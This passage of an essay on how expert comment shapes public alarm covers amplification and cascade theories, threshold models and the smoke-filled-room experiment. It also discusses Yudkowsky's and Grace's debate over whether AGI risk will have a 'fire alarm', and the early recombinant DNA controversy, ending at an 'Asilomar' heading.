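# How Expert Comment Shapes Public Alarm About a Risk Already in the News

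## What experts can change once a risk is in the news

Risk communication is the exchange of information about dangers among scientists, officials, journalists and the public. It includes expert comment, which is public statements about a risk by people credited with special knowledge of it. Since the 1970s, psychologists, sociologists, economists and legal scholars have tried to explain why some dangers cause widespread worry while others cause almost none, and what role experts play.

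Much of that work concerns how public alarm begins. But experts often have to decide what to say once a story is running and people are already worried.

Suppose a newspaper reports traces of an industrial solvent in a town's wells, and residents start buying bottled water. A toxicologist at the local university can warn that the danger is real or worse than reported, or she can reassure residents. She can correct a specific mistake, such as a reporter's confusion of parts per billion with parts per million, and the correction may raise or lower worry. She can redirect the worry by telling residents that the lead in their pipes matters more than the solvent, or that they should demand filters rather than an evacuation. Or she can say nothing and leave reporters to quote someone else.

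A comment can change how alarmed people are, how they frame the danger, and what residents, companies and governments then do. Framing means what people take the danger to be, whom they hold responsible and which remedies they consider. A scale from calming to frightening measures only the level of alarm, and these effects don't always change together. If the toxicologist persuades the town to worry about lead instead, its level of alarm may stay the same while its choice of which pipes to dig up changes.

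*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* describes a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food. News coverage of worrying but unpublished research made people see the food as riskier and less beneficial. The alarm faded when the coverage died down, but the perceived benefits stayed low for at least a year after the first reports. A pollster who asked only about risk would have missed this lasting effect.

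### How a signal becomes a public reaction

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, is the most widely used account of these processes. They wanted to explain why some events that technical experts rate as minor set off enormous reactions, while deadly, well-documented risks such as smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt leave most people unmoved. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the escaped radioactivity would probably kill no one, but the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and hardened opposition to nuclear power.

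Their explanation starts with signals, which are pieces of information about a risk that may come from personal experience (the water smells odd) or from someone else's report. Signals then travel through what they call stations, which include scientists who assess the risk, agencies that manage it, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and colleagues. Each station strengthens some parts of a message (amplification), weakens others (attenuation), drops some, adds material of its own and sends out a new message. Amplification and attenuation can each happen twice at one station, first when the message comes in and again when the new one goes out.

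Scientists are also on the list of stations, since they influence which parts of a risk other people hear about. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. Because the public was then intensely worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also putting a significant amount of the chemical into the air. Reporters, politicians and the public therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start, but not about the air.

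Kasperson and colleagues proposed a sequence for what happens inside a station. People filter what reaches them, because they can attend to only a fraction of it. They decode the message and draw inferences from it, usually with mental shortcuts. They attach values to it, such as whether it is about a chemical or about a company that lied, and check their reading against what friends and colleagues think. Then they decide whether to put up with the risk or do something about it, and some of them act. The toxicologist controls the message only at the beginning of this sequence. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Moussaïd and colleagues passed risk messages along chains of ten people. The messages grew shorter, less accurate and less like one another as they moved down the chains.

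Actions then have secondary effects, such as falling house prices, lost sales, lawsuits, new rules and distrust of institutions. People notice and react to these as well. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first celebrated. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter. Secondary effects can also raise the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world did more safety checks that required shutting down and restarting their reactors, which are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

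The paper's remark about prestige applies directly to experts who join a running story. People are more likely to pay attention to a message from an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates than to a press release from the nuclear industry, and a prestigious source can make up for thin factual content, at least for a while.

When experts argue in public, people become less sure of the facts, begin to doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and trust official spokespeople less. The authors expect this to increase concern among people who already fear the risk. A toxicologist who corrects an alarmist colleague may be right on every point, yet the town may mainly conclude that the experts disagree. Reassurance can also backfire. The authors suggest that when a regulator says a contaminant is a small risk compared with others, residents may take this as a sign that the people in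 charge do not care who gets hurt.

The 1988 paper presented these ideas as hypotheses and reported no experiment comparing how the public reacts when experts argue with how it reacts when they agree. Three decades later, Kasperson and colleagues still called their work a framework rather than a theory. They also observed that researchers had put more effort into measuring media coverage than into studying how it changes people's perception of a risk.

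The sociologists Steve Rayner and Arie Rip raised a deeper objection almost at once, that the word "amplify" implies a baseline. The obvious baseline is the true level of risk as experts measure it, but that makes the public's reaction a distortion by definition. The 1988 paper denies that there is such a thing as "true" and "distorted" risk. Yet it also sets out to explain strong reactions to risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", so it uses their assessment as a baseline anyway. *It was like the Titanic*, a critical essay on the framework from the James Hutton Institute, presses this objection. Anyone who calls coverage excessive needs to say how much would have been right, and the framework provides no scale for judging that.

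Some later users, including the sociologists Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett, have dropped the baseline and instead study how people come to hold views of a risk that others contest. That seems the right response, though it limits what researchers can conclude. They can establish that an interview with the toxicologist raised sales of bottled water even if they don't know how dangerous the solvent is, but to say that sales were too high, they would have to defend a view about that danger.

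### Why alarm feeds on itself

The framework maps where signals change but explains less about why worry keeps growing once it starts. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) supplied a mechanism, which they named an availability cascade. It relies on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Each person who voices a worry makes it easier for others to call to mind, so it seems more plausible and more people voice it.

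People come to share an alarm for different reasons, and the difference matters to anyone hoping to intervene. Some treat other people's beliefs as information about the risk. Suppose Ames says the waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts, but Ames seems to know, so Barr comes to agree. Cotton would have dismissed Ames alone but takes the two of them seriously. By the time Entin hears about the dump, all his friends believe it is dangerous, and he reasons that they can't all be wrong. None of them has tested the soil, but relying on others isn't foolish, because testing is expensive and other people's beliefs are often a fair guide.

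Others join to protect their reputations. An official reads the studies and privately concludes that the dump is harmless, but makes speeches about his deep concern because he does not want to look callous. Sceptics around him keep quiet because they notice that people who urge calm have to justify it at length, while nobody asks alarmed people to explain themselves.

The effect of a correction depends on why people joined the alarm. Where they took other people's belief as information, the shared belief may be wide but has little evidence behind it, and Kuran and Sunstein point out that a small shock can shift it. One credible expert with data might be enough. Where people joined to protect their reputations, many already doubt the story, and fresh data will not help them much. An expert who dissents openly makes it safer for them to do the same by facing criticism first. Kuran and Sunstein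 cite Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people often repeated a unanimous wrong answer about the lengths of lines but seldom did so once one other person disagreed with the group.

Some people's comments have more influence than others'. If a spokesman for the chemical industry releases reassuring data, many listeners will discount the data, and some will suspect a cover-up and worry more. A senior official has more influence than a clerk, and five people with strong convictions may have more than fifty with mild ones.

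Cascades can also lead people to dismiss a risk. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein imagine a prominent columnist who declares that fears about a site are unjustified. One reader believes the alarmed majority and says so, while another believes it too but feigns calm because the columnist could damage her career. If enough readers hide their alarm as she does, a community may dismiss a grave danger. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for the general condition in which people hide their worries and mistake one another's composure for real calm.

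The theory is a persuasive account of how scares could grow, but it is harder to say how many do grow this way. Kuran and Sunstein's main cases, including the Love Canal waste site and the apple chemical Alar, are episodes they had already judged to be costly mistakes, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether people who voice the same fear are convinced of it or voice it only because that seems prudent.

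### Attention and concern

Public alarm also ends, or at least moves to another problem. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in American domestic politics. At first, some experts are alarmed about a problem, which is often at its worst then, but the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event brings sudden alarm, together with a cheerful confidence that the country can fix the problem quickly. People gradually learn what a fix would cost, and that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about it, and some get bored. Attention shifts to a newer problem, and the old one gets much less for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

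The public in this story stops thinking about the problem without deciding that it was imaginary. This illustrates the difference between concern, which is how dangerous people say a risk is, and salience, which is how much of their attention it takes up compared with everything else. Pollsters measure concern by asking how worried someone is about, say, polluted water. They measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country and seeing whether anyone mentions water. A person can answer "very worried" to the first question and "the economy" to the second without contradicting themselves.

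Expert comment may change a risk's salience or how serious people think it is. An interview with a famous scientist can make a risk front-page news without persuading anyone that it is worse than they thought. Politicians have more reason to respond to a worry that voters raise unprompted than to one that voters mention only when asked, so a rise in salience alone may have consequences.

Downs thought that public alarm has effects that last after attention fades, because the agencies and programmes governments create during the alarm tend to survive it. He offered his cycle as an observation, without measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985) looked for evidence in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came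 during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Activity then declined but did not return to its old level. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before.

This fits Downs well, but it does not show that public concern led to the agencies, since the Depression and the Second World War would have produced both. Downs also confined his cycle mainly to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit others and no longer excite the public, so it may not apply to a danger that could strike everybody. Still, the cycle gives experts a reason to propose remedies while attention is high, when a proposal has some chance of leading to a funded office.

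### One voice among a hundred

Granovetter's (1978) model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* helps show how much a single comment can matter. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's own example was a riot, but the model can also describe residents speaking up about the wells. Suppose a town has 100 residents with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The resident with threshold 0 speaks unprompted, which is enough for the resident with threshold 1 to speak. Those two bring in the resident with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are speaking.

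If the resident whose threshold was 1 becomes a little more cautious and needs to hear two others before speaking, the outcome changes. The first resident speaks, but nobody now has a threshold of 1, so the other 99 stay silent. The two towns are almost identical, yet Granovetter imagined the newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

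*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general rule that a cascade reaches everyone only if, for every number *L* from 0 to 99, more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or less. The second town fails this test at *L* = 1, because only one person there has a threshold of 1 or less.

If the toxicologist speaks in that second town, two people are speaking, she and the first resident. Both residents with threshold 2 then join in, which makes four. Those with thresholds 3 and 4 follow, and the cascade continues through the rest of the town, so her one comment adds 99 speakers.

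Her comment does far less in a town where sixty of the 100 residents are already speaking. If the cascade is still moving through evenly spread thresholds, all 100 will speak with or without her, but her comment gets them there in twenty rounds instead of forty. If it has stopped because the other forty each need to hear eighty voices, hers makes sixty-one and nobody else joins in. She restarts it only if it has stopped at another one-person gap, and then she adds forty at most.

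| Town | Residents who speak without her | Residents who speak with her | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0, 1, 2 ... 99 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The same, with threshold 1 changed to 2 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Sixty speaking, the other forty need eighty voices | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Sixty speaking, with threshold 60 changed to 61 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

A late comment therefore has less room to change how many people speak, but it may have more room to change what they speak about. For example, an expert with a definite proposal could influence sixty worried residents who have not settled whether they want filters, an evacuation or somebody's resignation. The model cannot confirm this because it includes only the number of people speaking, not what they say.

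In its simplest form, the model also counts every voice equally, though a toxicologist's presumably counts for more. Granovetter showed how to relax this assumption. Suppose someone will act once half of a crowd of 100 has acted, and 48 have. If he has twenty friends there, fifteen of whom have acted, and he gives each friend double weight, the 48 percent becomes 52.5 percent and he joins. One could weight experts in the same way. The model has no place for an expert who reassures, and adding one would be harder, because nobody in it speaks against the crowd or falls silent after speaking.

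The outcome's sensitivity to a single person is also partly an artefact of Granovetter's assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko let people sometimes speak a little too early or hold back a little too long, one-person gaps in the thresholds affected the outcome much less. They also note that the original paper did not test the model on real crowds. The toxicologist's 99 extra speakers are best treated as a possibility that the arithmetic allows, not an estimate of what experts usually achieve.

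### What would have happened anyway

The last column of the table gives the counterfactual effect of the comment, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the expert kept quiet. The table shows both outcomes, but in real life only one occurs. A historian of either town would find that the toxicologist spoke and that all 100 residents ended up speaking, even though her comment made no difference to the final count in the first town and accounted for nearly all of it in the second.

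In real episodes, experts tend to comment after something has happened, and that event may be alarming people on its own. Reporters choose whom to quote, and may choose an expert who suits the existing mood. If an expert declines an interview, a colleague might give it and say much the same, or someone less careful might comment instead.

Experiments deal with some of this by randomly assigning people to read a comment or not. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the rival voices, the neighbours and the weeks of coverage. Historical cases require indirect evidence, such as whether worry was already rising before the expert spoke, whether a similar place without the comment went the same way, and whether the decision-makers mentioned the comment at the time. This evidence is often better for changes in framing and action than for changes in the level of alarm. A five-point rise in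 the town's worry in the week of the interview could have many causes, but if the council adopts an unusual filter that only the toxicologist had proposed, it probably got the idea from the toxicologist.

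## The smoke-filled room experiment and the AI fire-alarm argument

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) tested how people respond to the same sign of danger in different company. The two psychologists gave students a questionnaire to fill out in a room, then let white smoke flow in through a vent until the air was unpleasant to breathe. They wanted to see who would report it.

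Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors instructed to show no concern, only 10 percent did. That is not very strange, since two strangers who ignore smoke might know something about the building. In another version, all three people were real participants with no such knowledge. If they had behaved as people did alone, the chance of all three staying put would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2 percent, so someone should have reported the smoke in about 98 percent of groups. Someone did in only three of the eight groups, or 38 percent, and only one of the 24 participants reported it in the first four minutes. Eight groups are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

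Afterwards, the participants who had stayed silent said they had decided there was no fire, not that they had been frightened and kept quiet. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, several for smog that the experimenters had pumped in to imitate a city, and two, from different groups, for a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the others in the room.

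The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, with each participant trying to look calm and taking the other two participants' calm faces as a sign that nothing was wrong.

People who stay calm may be privately alarmed and hiding it for fear of looking foolish, or other people's composure may have persuaded them that the smoke is steam. Latané and Darley's view was closer to the second explanation. The difference matters to an expert who is thinking of speaking up, because people who are hiding alarm need permission to act on it, while people who believe the smoke is steam first need a reason to worry. The participants' own accounts suggest that they did believe it, though someone who stayed put out of embarrassment might not know or admit it.

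Embarrassment can't be the only reason people in groups fail to act. In a companion experiment by Darley and Latané, students heard someone in another room having what sounded like a severe seizure. Those who thought they were the only listener were much more likely to help than those who thought four others could hear it too, and on average they reacted in less than a third of the time. The listeners could not see one another, so nobody could look foolish, but each could assume that somebody else was dealing with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A scientist may likewise say nothing about a contaminated well because they assume a better-known colleague will comment.

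Later research supports the basic finding but narrows it. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, updated a 1981 review with a meta-analysis of the many studies in which the presence of other people made someone less likely to help. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* summarizes meta-analytic evidence that the effect is weaker when people perceive a situation as dangerous. So the presence of others probably discourages people from speaking up most when they are still unsure whether there is any danger.

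*Bystander Effect* (2019) reports on a study of CCTV footage from cities in several countries, which found that large crowds may be much more helpful in emergencies than psychologists had thought. This is compatible with the smoke experiment, because a large crowd can be likely to include someone who helps even when each person in it is unlikely to. If each person in a crowd of fifty has only a 5 percent chance of stepping in, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one does is still 92 percent. Similarly, when millions of people have heard of a risk, some will speak up even if inhibition is strong.

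Other people can also prompt someone to act. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested how 150 people, one at a time, responded to a fire alarm. Compared with a control group, participants were less likely to leave when a bystander stayed and more likely to leave when the bystander left.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky based an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, on the smoke experiment. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the earliest people to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Some researchers said that AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful safety work on it yet. Yudkowsky thought they were in effect waiting for an event that would make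 it clear to everyone that it was time to start, and he argued that no such event would come.

Yudkowsky first claims that people hide their fear and misunderstand why they hesitate. Someone who sees smoke coming from under a door and stays in her seat may think she stays because she is unsure whether there is a fire. But she would walk out if a fire alarm rang, even though most alarms are false and smoke is better evidence. If doubt about the fire were keeping her there, she should hesitate even more when the alarm rings. Yudkowsky concludes that she is instead unsure what others will think of her.

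The next premise is that a fire alarm makes it socially safe to react because it creates common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal all smell smoke and suspect a fire. Ann doesn't know that Ben suspects one, and even if she guesses that he does, she can't tell whether he knows that she does too. If she stands up, she may be the only one. On Yudkowsky's account, an alarm solves this problem because all three hear it, each can tell that the others hear it, and all of them know what people are supposed to do when it rings. The alarm would make it safe to react even if it were poor evidence of fire.

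Yudkowsky's third premise, which takes up most of the essay, is that AGI will have no such alarm. There will be signs, but people will always be able to argue about them. He points out that even inventors, who know more than anyone outside their projects, misjudge how close they are to success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.

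Yudkowsky also argues that researchers tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. But work at the frontier always feels hard, because people stop paying experts to do something once a graduate student can do it in a week. Achievements are also ambiguous evidence of how close AGI is. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess takes less general intelligence than many had supposed. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the program that mastered the game of Go, was a more worrying sign because its methods were more general, but he conceded that anyone could explain it away the same way.

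He also doubted that much thought went into confident forecasts. At one conference he asked a panel of eminent researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of this happening within 44 years. Others, asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, gave even odds within 121 years, although the questions mean nearly the same thing. The gap may be weaker evidence of careless forecasting than it looks, because the second group had first given dates for a series of individual jobs and may have felt they had to put "all occupations" later than any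 of them.

Yudkowsky concludes from these premises that waiting is a mistake. He asks readers to imagine that they think AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, that everyone else thinks so too, and that everyone agrees on what should be done. If acting now feels much easier to them than it did before, uncertainty about the date was not what was stopping them. He also argues that if such agreement ever came, plenty of people would already be working on the problem, so anyone who had waited for it would be starting late.

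He seems right that no single technical advance will convince everybody. But he expected the conversation to stay much the same until very near the end, with heads of major AI research groups still writing articles against worrying about the destruction of all life. Instead, in 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others still dismissed the idea, so there was no common knowledge, but voicing the worry had become much easier.

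### What real alarms do

Katja Grace (2021), who ran that survey and works at the research group AI Impacts, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She accepts, at least provisionally, that people are less cautious when others are watching. She doubts that fire alarms fix this or that people are waiting for one.

One of Grace's reasons is that groups often ignore fire alarms. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing alarm. A lone participant jumped up to investigate, while participants sitting with actors stayed where they were. Dominic Abrams, the psychologist in the film, told her that the participants were real but that his team never wrote the experiment up, so the rerun is little better than an anecdote. She also mentions the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, where ten people died, all of them in the restaurant. An evacuation expert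 said that people who had paid for their meals thought they had time to finish them, although they could see the smoke and hear the alarms. Grace isn't sure how well the evidence supports that explanation of the deaths.

*Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* (Porzycki, Schmidt-Polończyk and Wąs, 2018) describes a better-documented case, from a road tunnel in Poland. Researchers had a bus carrying 50 students stop halfway through the tunnel and surrounded it with artificial smoke. The students knew they were in an evacuation experiment, but nobody had told them to expect smoke or what to do about it, and the driver had orders to give no hints. When the students saw the smoke, they talked about it. When a siren went off, they all became alarmed but stayed in their seats. Then a voice message told them to leave for the nearest emergency exit. Nine people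 got up, in groups of four and five, and the next few followed 23 seconds later.

The experiment had no comparison group that heard only the siren, so some students might have moved without the message if they had waited longer. Still, the order of events fits Grace's view that people want someone to tell them what to do. Practice also helped. The first student took 37 seconds to leave the bus in that run, but only three to six seconds in later runs, when the students knew the tunnel and the drill. Jelenewicz writes in *Fire Alarm Doesn't Guarantee Building Occupants Will Evacuate* that some people also respond slowly because they don't recognise the signal, don't know the proper response, or find the system less credible after false alarms.

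If people often ignore alarms, the claim that alarms create common knowledge has a problem. Someone who hears an alarm has probably seen others ignore one before, so she can't be certain that the people around her think leaving is sensible, let alone that they are certain she thinks so. Common knowledge requires both of these certainties, and the same certainty at every further level of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

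Grace thinks fire alarms work in several other ways. They wake people up, and their unbearable noise gives even people who aren't afraid a reason to go outside. Students in a university dormitory leave because they will get in trouble with the authorities if they stay, so they can leave without admitting to being afraid. Leaving may also be a norm that cooperative people follow.

Alarms also supply impersonal evidence. Someone who searches the house because she thinks she smells smoke is relying on her own judgement, and her housemates may think she is being silly. If an alarm has gone off, the same search looks reasonable. Pointing to evidence that others can check works similarly. Grace's examples for AI include programs that could already write code, and a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave about a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

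Most of these influences come in degrees and can occur separately, and several are things that people build or do. Grace suggests that the news that Stephen Hawking considered AI a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo, because somebody else had taken responsibility for judging the danger. If she is right, an expert's comment can partly serve as the alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never come.

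### Alarm that grows by small steps

Grace instead describes people who raise a concern tentatively to see how others respond. One person asks, with mild curiosity, whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and says it might be smoke. A third goes to look, and a fourth mentions the dry grass in the next room. At each step people adjust their own concern to what they have heard, and the group gradually becomes worried or drops the subject.

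The process can also reduce alarm. She was once standing with colleagues in a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. They traded jokes about bombs, and the conversation moved on. She stayed worried and discreetly looked it up on her phone.

To see whether societies need a fire alarm, she briefly reviewed some large risks. For climate change, different people would name different events as the alarm, and she knows of none that settled the matter. For the ozone layer, the nearest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which seems to have prompted national bans on the chemicals responsible, but worried scientists had been investigating before then. For recombinant DNA, concern spread from a few scientists while others objected until the end. Worry about COVID-19 rose and fell in waves and differed greatly between individuals. The bombing of Hiroshima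 comes closest to a moment when the whole world took a danger seriously. Even then, it isn't obvious what "evacuating" would have meant, and Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

This brief survey draws partly on memory and Wikipedia, and includes only risks that people came to worry about. It shows that concern can grow without an alarm, but it can't show how often concern fails to grow or comes too late. A defender of Yudkowsky could accept every example and reply that the responses were slow because there was no alarm. COVID-19 spread around the world despite people's concern, and the climate is still warming.

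Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about what to do if there will be no alarm. Suppose someone has looked at the evidence on AGI and decided that little needs doing yet. Yudkowsky urges her to distrust the feeling that it is too early, because that feeling will never go away. Grace says she should ask whether embarrassment has biased her judgement, correct for that and keep watching the evidence. Grace's advice seems better, because the lack of an alarm isn't evidence of how close the danger is. It is a reason not to wait for agreement, but the decision to act should still rest on evidence of danger.

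She also suggests that embarrassment may sometimes do good. Some people take fright too easily, and shame may keep them from taking wasteful precautions. Three people also have more information than one, so a group that stays calm may be right. There was no fire in the smoke experiment, but this is only weak evidence that groups judge danger well, since the participants had no way of knowing it. It does illustrate why experiments can't easily show that groups react too little to real danger, since experimenters can't expose people to it.

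The "fear shame" hypothesis, as Grace calls it, is that people suppress caution because they expect others to judge their fear. She concludes that it is partly true but too narrow, because many actions that reveal no fear feel just as hard in front of others, such as wearing a cape in public, correcting a professor's equation or being the first to dance. Perhaps walking out of a smoky room is hard because it looks like an attempt to get others to follow, and it hurts when nobody does.

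The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens if a participant announces that she is an unreasonably cautious person and is going outside. If people stay in the room to hide their fear, the announcement should make leaving harder, because it reveals her fear. If they stay because leaving looks like an attempt to lead, it should make leaving easier, because the others will know they needn't follow. Grace's intuition is that leaving would be easier, but she based this only on introspection.

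### After some people have left the room

Many people announce their fears loudly, often with little evidence, although the experiments suggest that shame about fear should make them play their worries down. Grace argues that this is because people mostly mind criticism from their own community. If the yellow party worries about a plague of frogs and the green party laughs at the idea, a yellow supporter who warns of frogs will get applause from everyone whose opinion she values. She has no reason to play the worry down, and may feel awkward if she voices it too quietly.

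Grace thinks the people in the smoke-filled room could split into two opposed groups if the room were big enough and the fire slow enough. The first person to walk out stakes her reputation on there being a fire. That makes it easier for a second to leave, and then a third, much as in Granovetter's threshold model. If the question stays open for a long time, there is one group in the car park and another indoors, each fond of its own members and resentful of the other. Staying or leaving then shows which group a person belongs to, and embarrassment discourages people from switching either way.

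This part of her essay matters most for experts who comment on a risk already in the news, because by then some people have usually left the room. It also has the least evidence behind it. Grace presents it as her own psychological speculation, and camps could not have formed in Latané and Darley's experiment, which exposed groups of three to a few minutes of smoke. She sees the pattern in arguments over climate change and COVID-19, but party politics could have divided people over those even without anything like a smoke-filled room.

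When nobody has yet voiced concern, an expert's warning can make others feel free to do so. Suppose the town from the earlier example has just heard about the solvent in its wells, and everyone privately wonders whether to worry. If the toxicologist says on local radio that she is concerned, a resident can raise the matter at work by quoting her, without having to defend a judgement of his own. He also knows that many of his colleagues heard the same interview. The toxicologist may also be less easily misled by other people's calm. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* cites a study in which experts relied less than untrained people on information from others.

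For the same reason, her reassurance is powerful at this stage. A trusted toxicologist who tells the town not to worry is like the actor who keeps filling in the questionnaire, except that people have better reason to follow her. Even her silence can reassure residents, but only if they know she has heard the news and take it to mean that all is well.

Several of the remedies at the end of Grace's essay suit this stage. She recommends going first, since the step from nobody to one person often makes the most difference, and responding with curiosity when someone else raises an odd-sounding worry. She also suggests smaller groups, because five people can find out what the others think far more easily than five hundred can. A meeting organiser might therefore have people talk in pairs before anyone speaks to the whole room. Surveys of expert opinion also help by giving worried people something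 to cite.

An expert's permission to worry matters much less once the town has divided. The residents campaigning about the wells already give it to one another, and those who think the campaign is hysterical don't want it. If the toxicologist says that the solvent exceeds the safe limit, campaigners may put her words on a placard, while their opponents decide that she is one of the campaigners. Those opponents may then discount whatever she says next, including a correction that supports their own side. If she says instead that the danger is small, the campaigners may dismiss her in the same way.

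A poll might miss this. Suppose her warning makes ten residents in one camp more worried and ten in the other less worried, by equal amounts. The council now has a more divided town to deal with, but the average level of worry hasn't changed, so a pollster who reports only the average will conclude that her comment had no effect.

Grace thinks taking sides may help concern spread, because someone who would never have been the first to leave can join a group that already looks respectable. She suspects that taking sides also makes it harder for everyone to join in the end, but says she had given the matter only a few minutes' thought.

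Grace's remedies that rely on authority may work better in a divided town, because they don't require people to change their minds about the danger. In a second filmed test she describes, people who had sat through a fire alarm moved quickly when a warden in a vest told them to go. She also recommends having people write cautious policies in advance and at a distance, where caution won't embarrass them. An institution could create its own alarm by choosing a measurable threshold and getting the relevant authorities to agree beforehand on what happens if a measurement crosses it. Had the council agreed years ago to fit filters at a certain concentration of solvent, a councillor from either camp could vote for them now without seeming to change sides. The toxicologist would have been most useful when the council was choosing that concentration, because people may argue over any number she proposes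 during the dispute.

A risk can also be at different stages for different audiences. The town may have split into camps while chemists at the water company still feel unable to mention the solvent at work. The toxicologist's interview may still serve as permission for those chemists, even as their neighbours treat it as a badge. Anonymous surveys could help researchers distinguish the two effects. If her comment worked as permission, more chemists would voice concern openly afterwards, but their anonymous answers about the danger would change little. If it worked as a badge, the two camps' anonymous answers should move further apart.

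## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1977: scientists raise the alarm first

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. They began to worry about their own experiments before the public had heard of them, unlike the toxicologist in the earlier example, who comments on a story that reporters have already broken. Four years after their first public letter, a city council had suspended some of the research and a US senator was proposing fines of up to $10,000 a day for laboratories that broke federal rules.

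### Two letters

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One step would have put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and postponed that step. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces how the worry then spread through the field. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, during the later dispute, so he had first-hand knowledge of it but was not neutral.

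In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made joining DNA far easier. Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside about half an hour for it on the last morning. Those still present voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. A smaller majority voted to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* that September. At the time, hardly anyone outside the field knew about the possible hazards.

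The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 its members published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in which they asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off experiments that would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins, or that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

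The committee chose which experiments to ask scientists to halt partly by considering what their colleagues would accept. It asked researchers only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, later explained that the arguments about those experiments were vaguer and that colleagues would have been slower to accept a halt. Berg recalled that the members thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but none of them could say the risk was zero.

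The committee held a press conference, and the story reached the newspapers. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the halt. The scientists were clearly leading at this stage, because the public had learned whatever it knew of the danger from the people doing the research.

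### Asilomar

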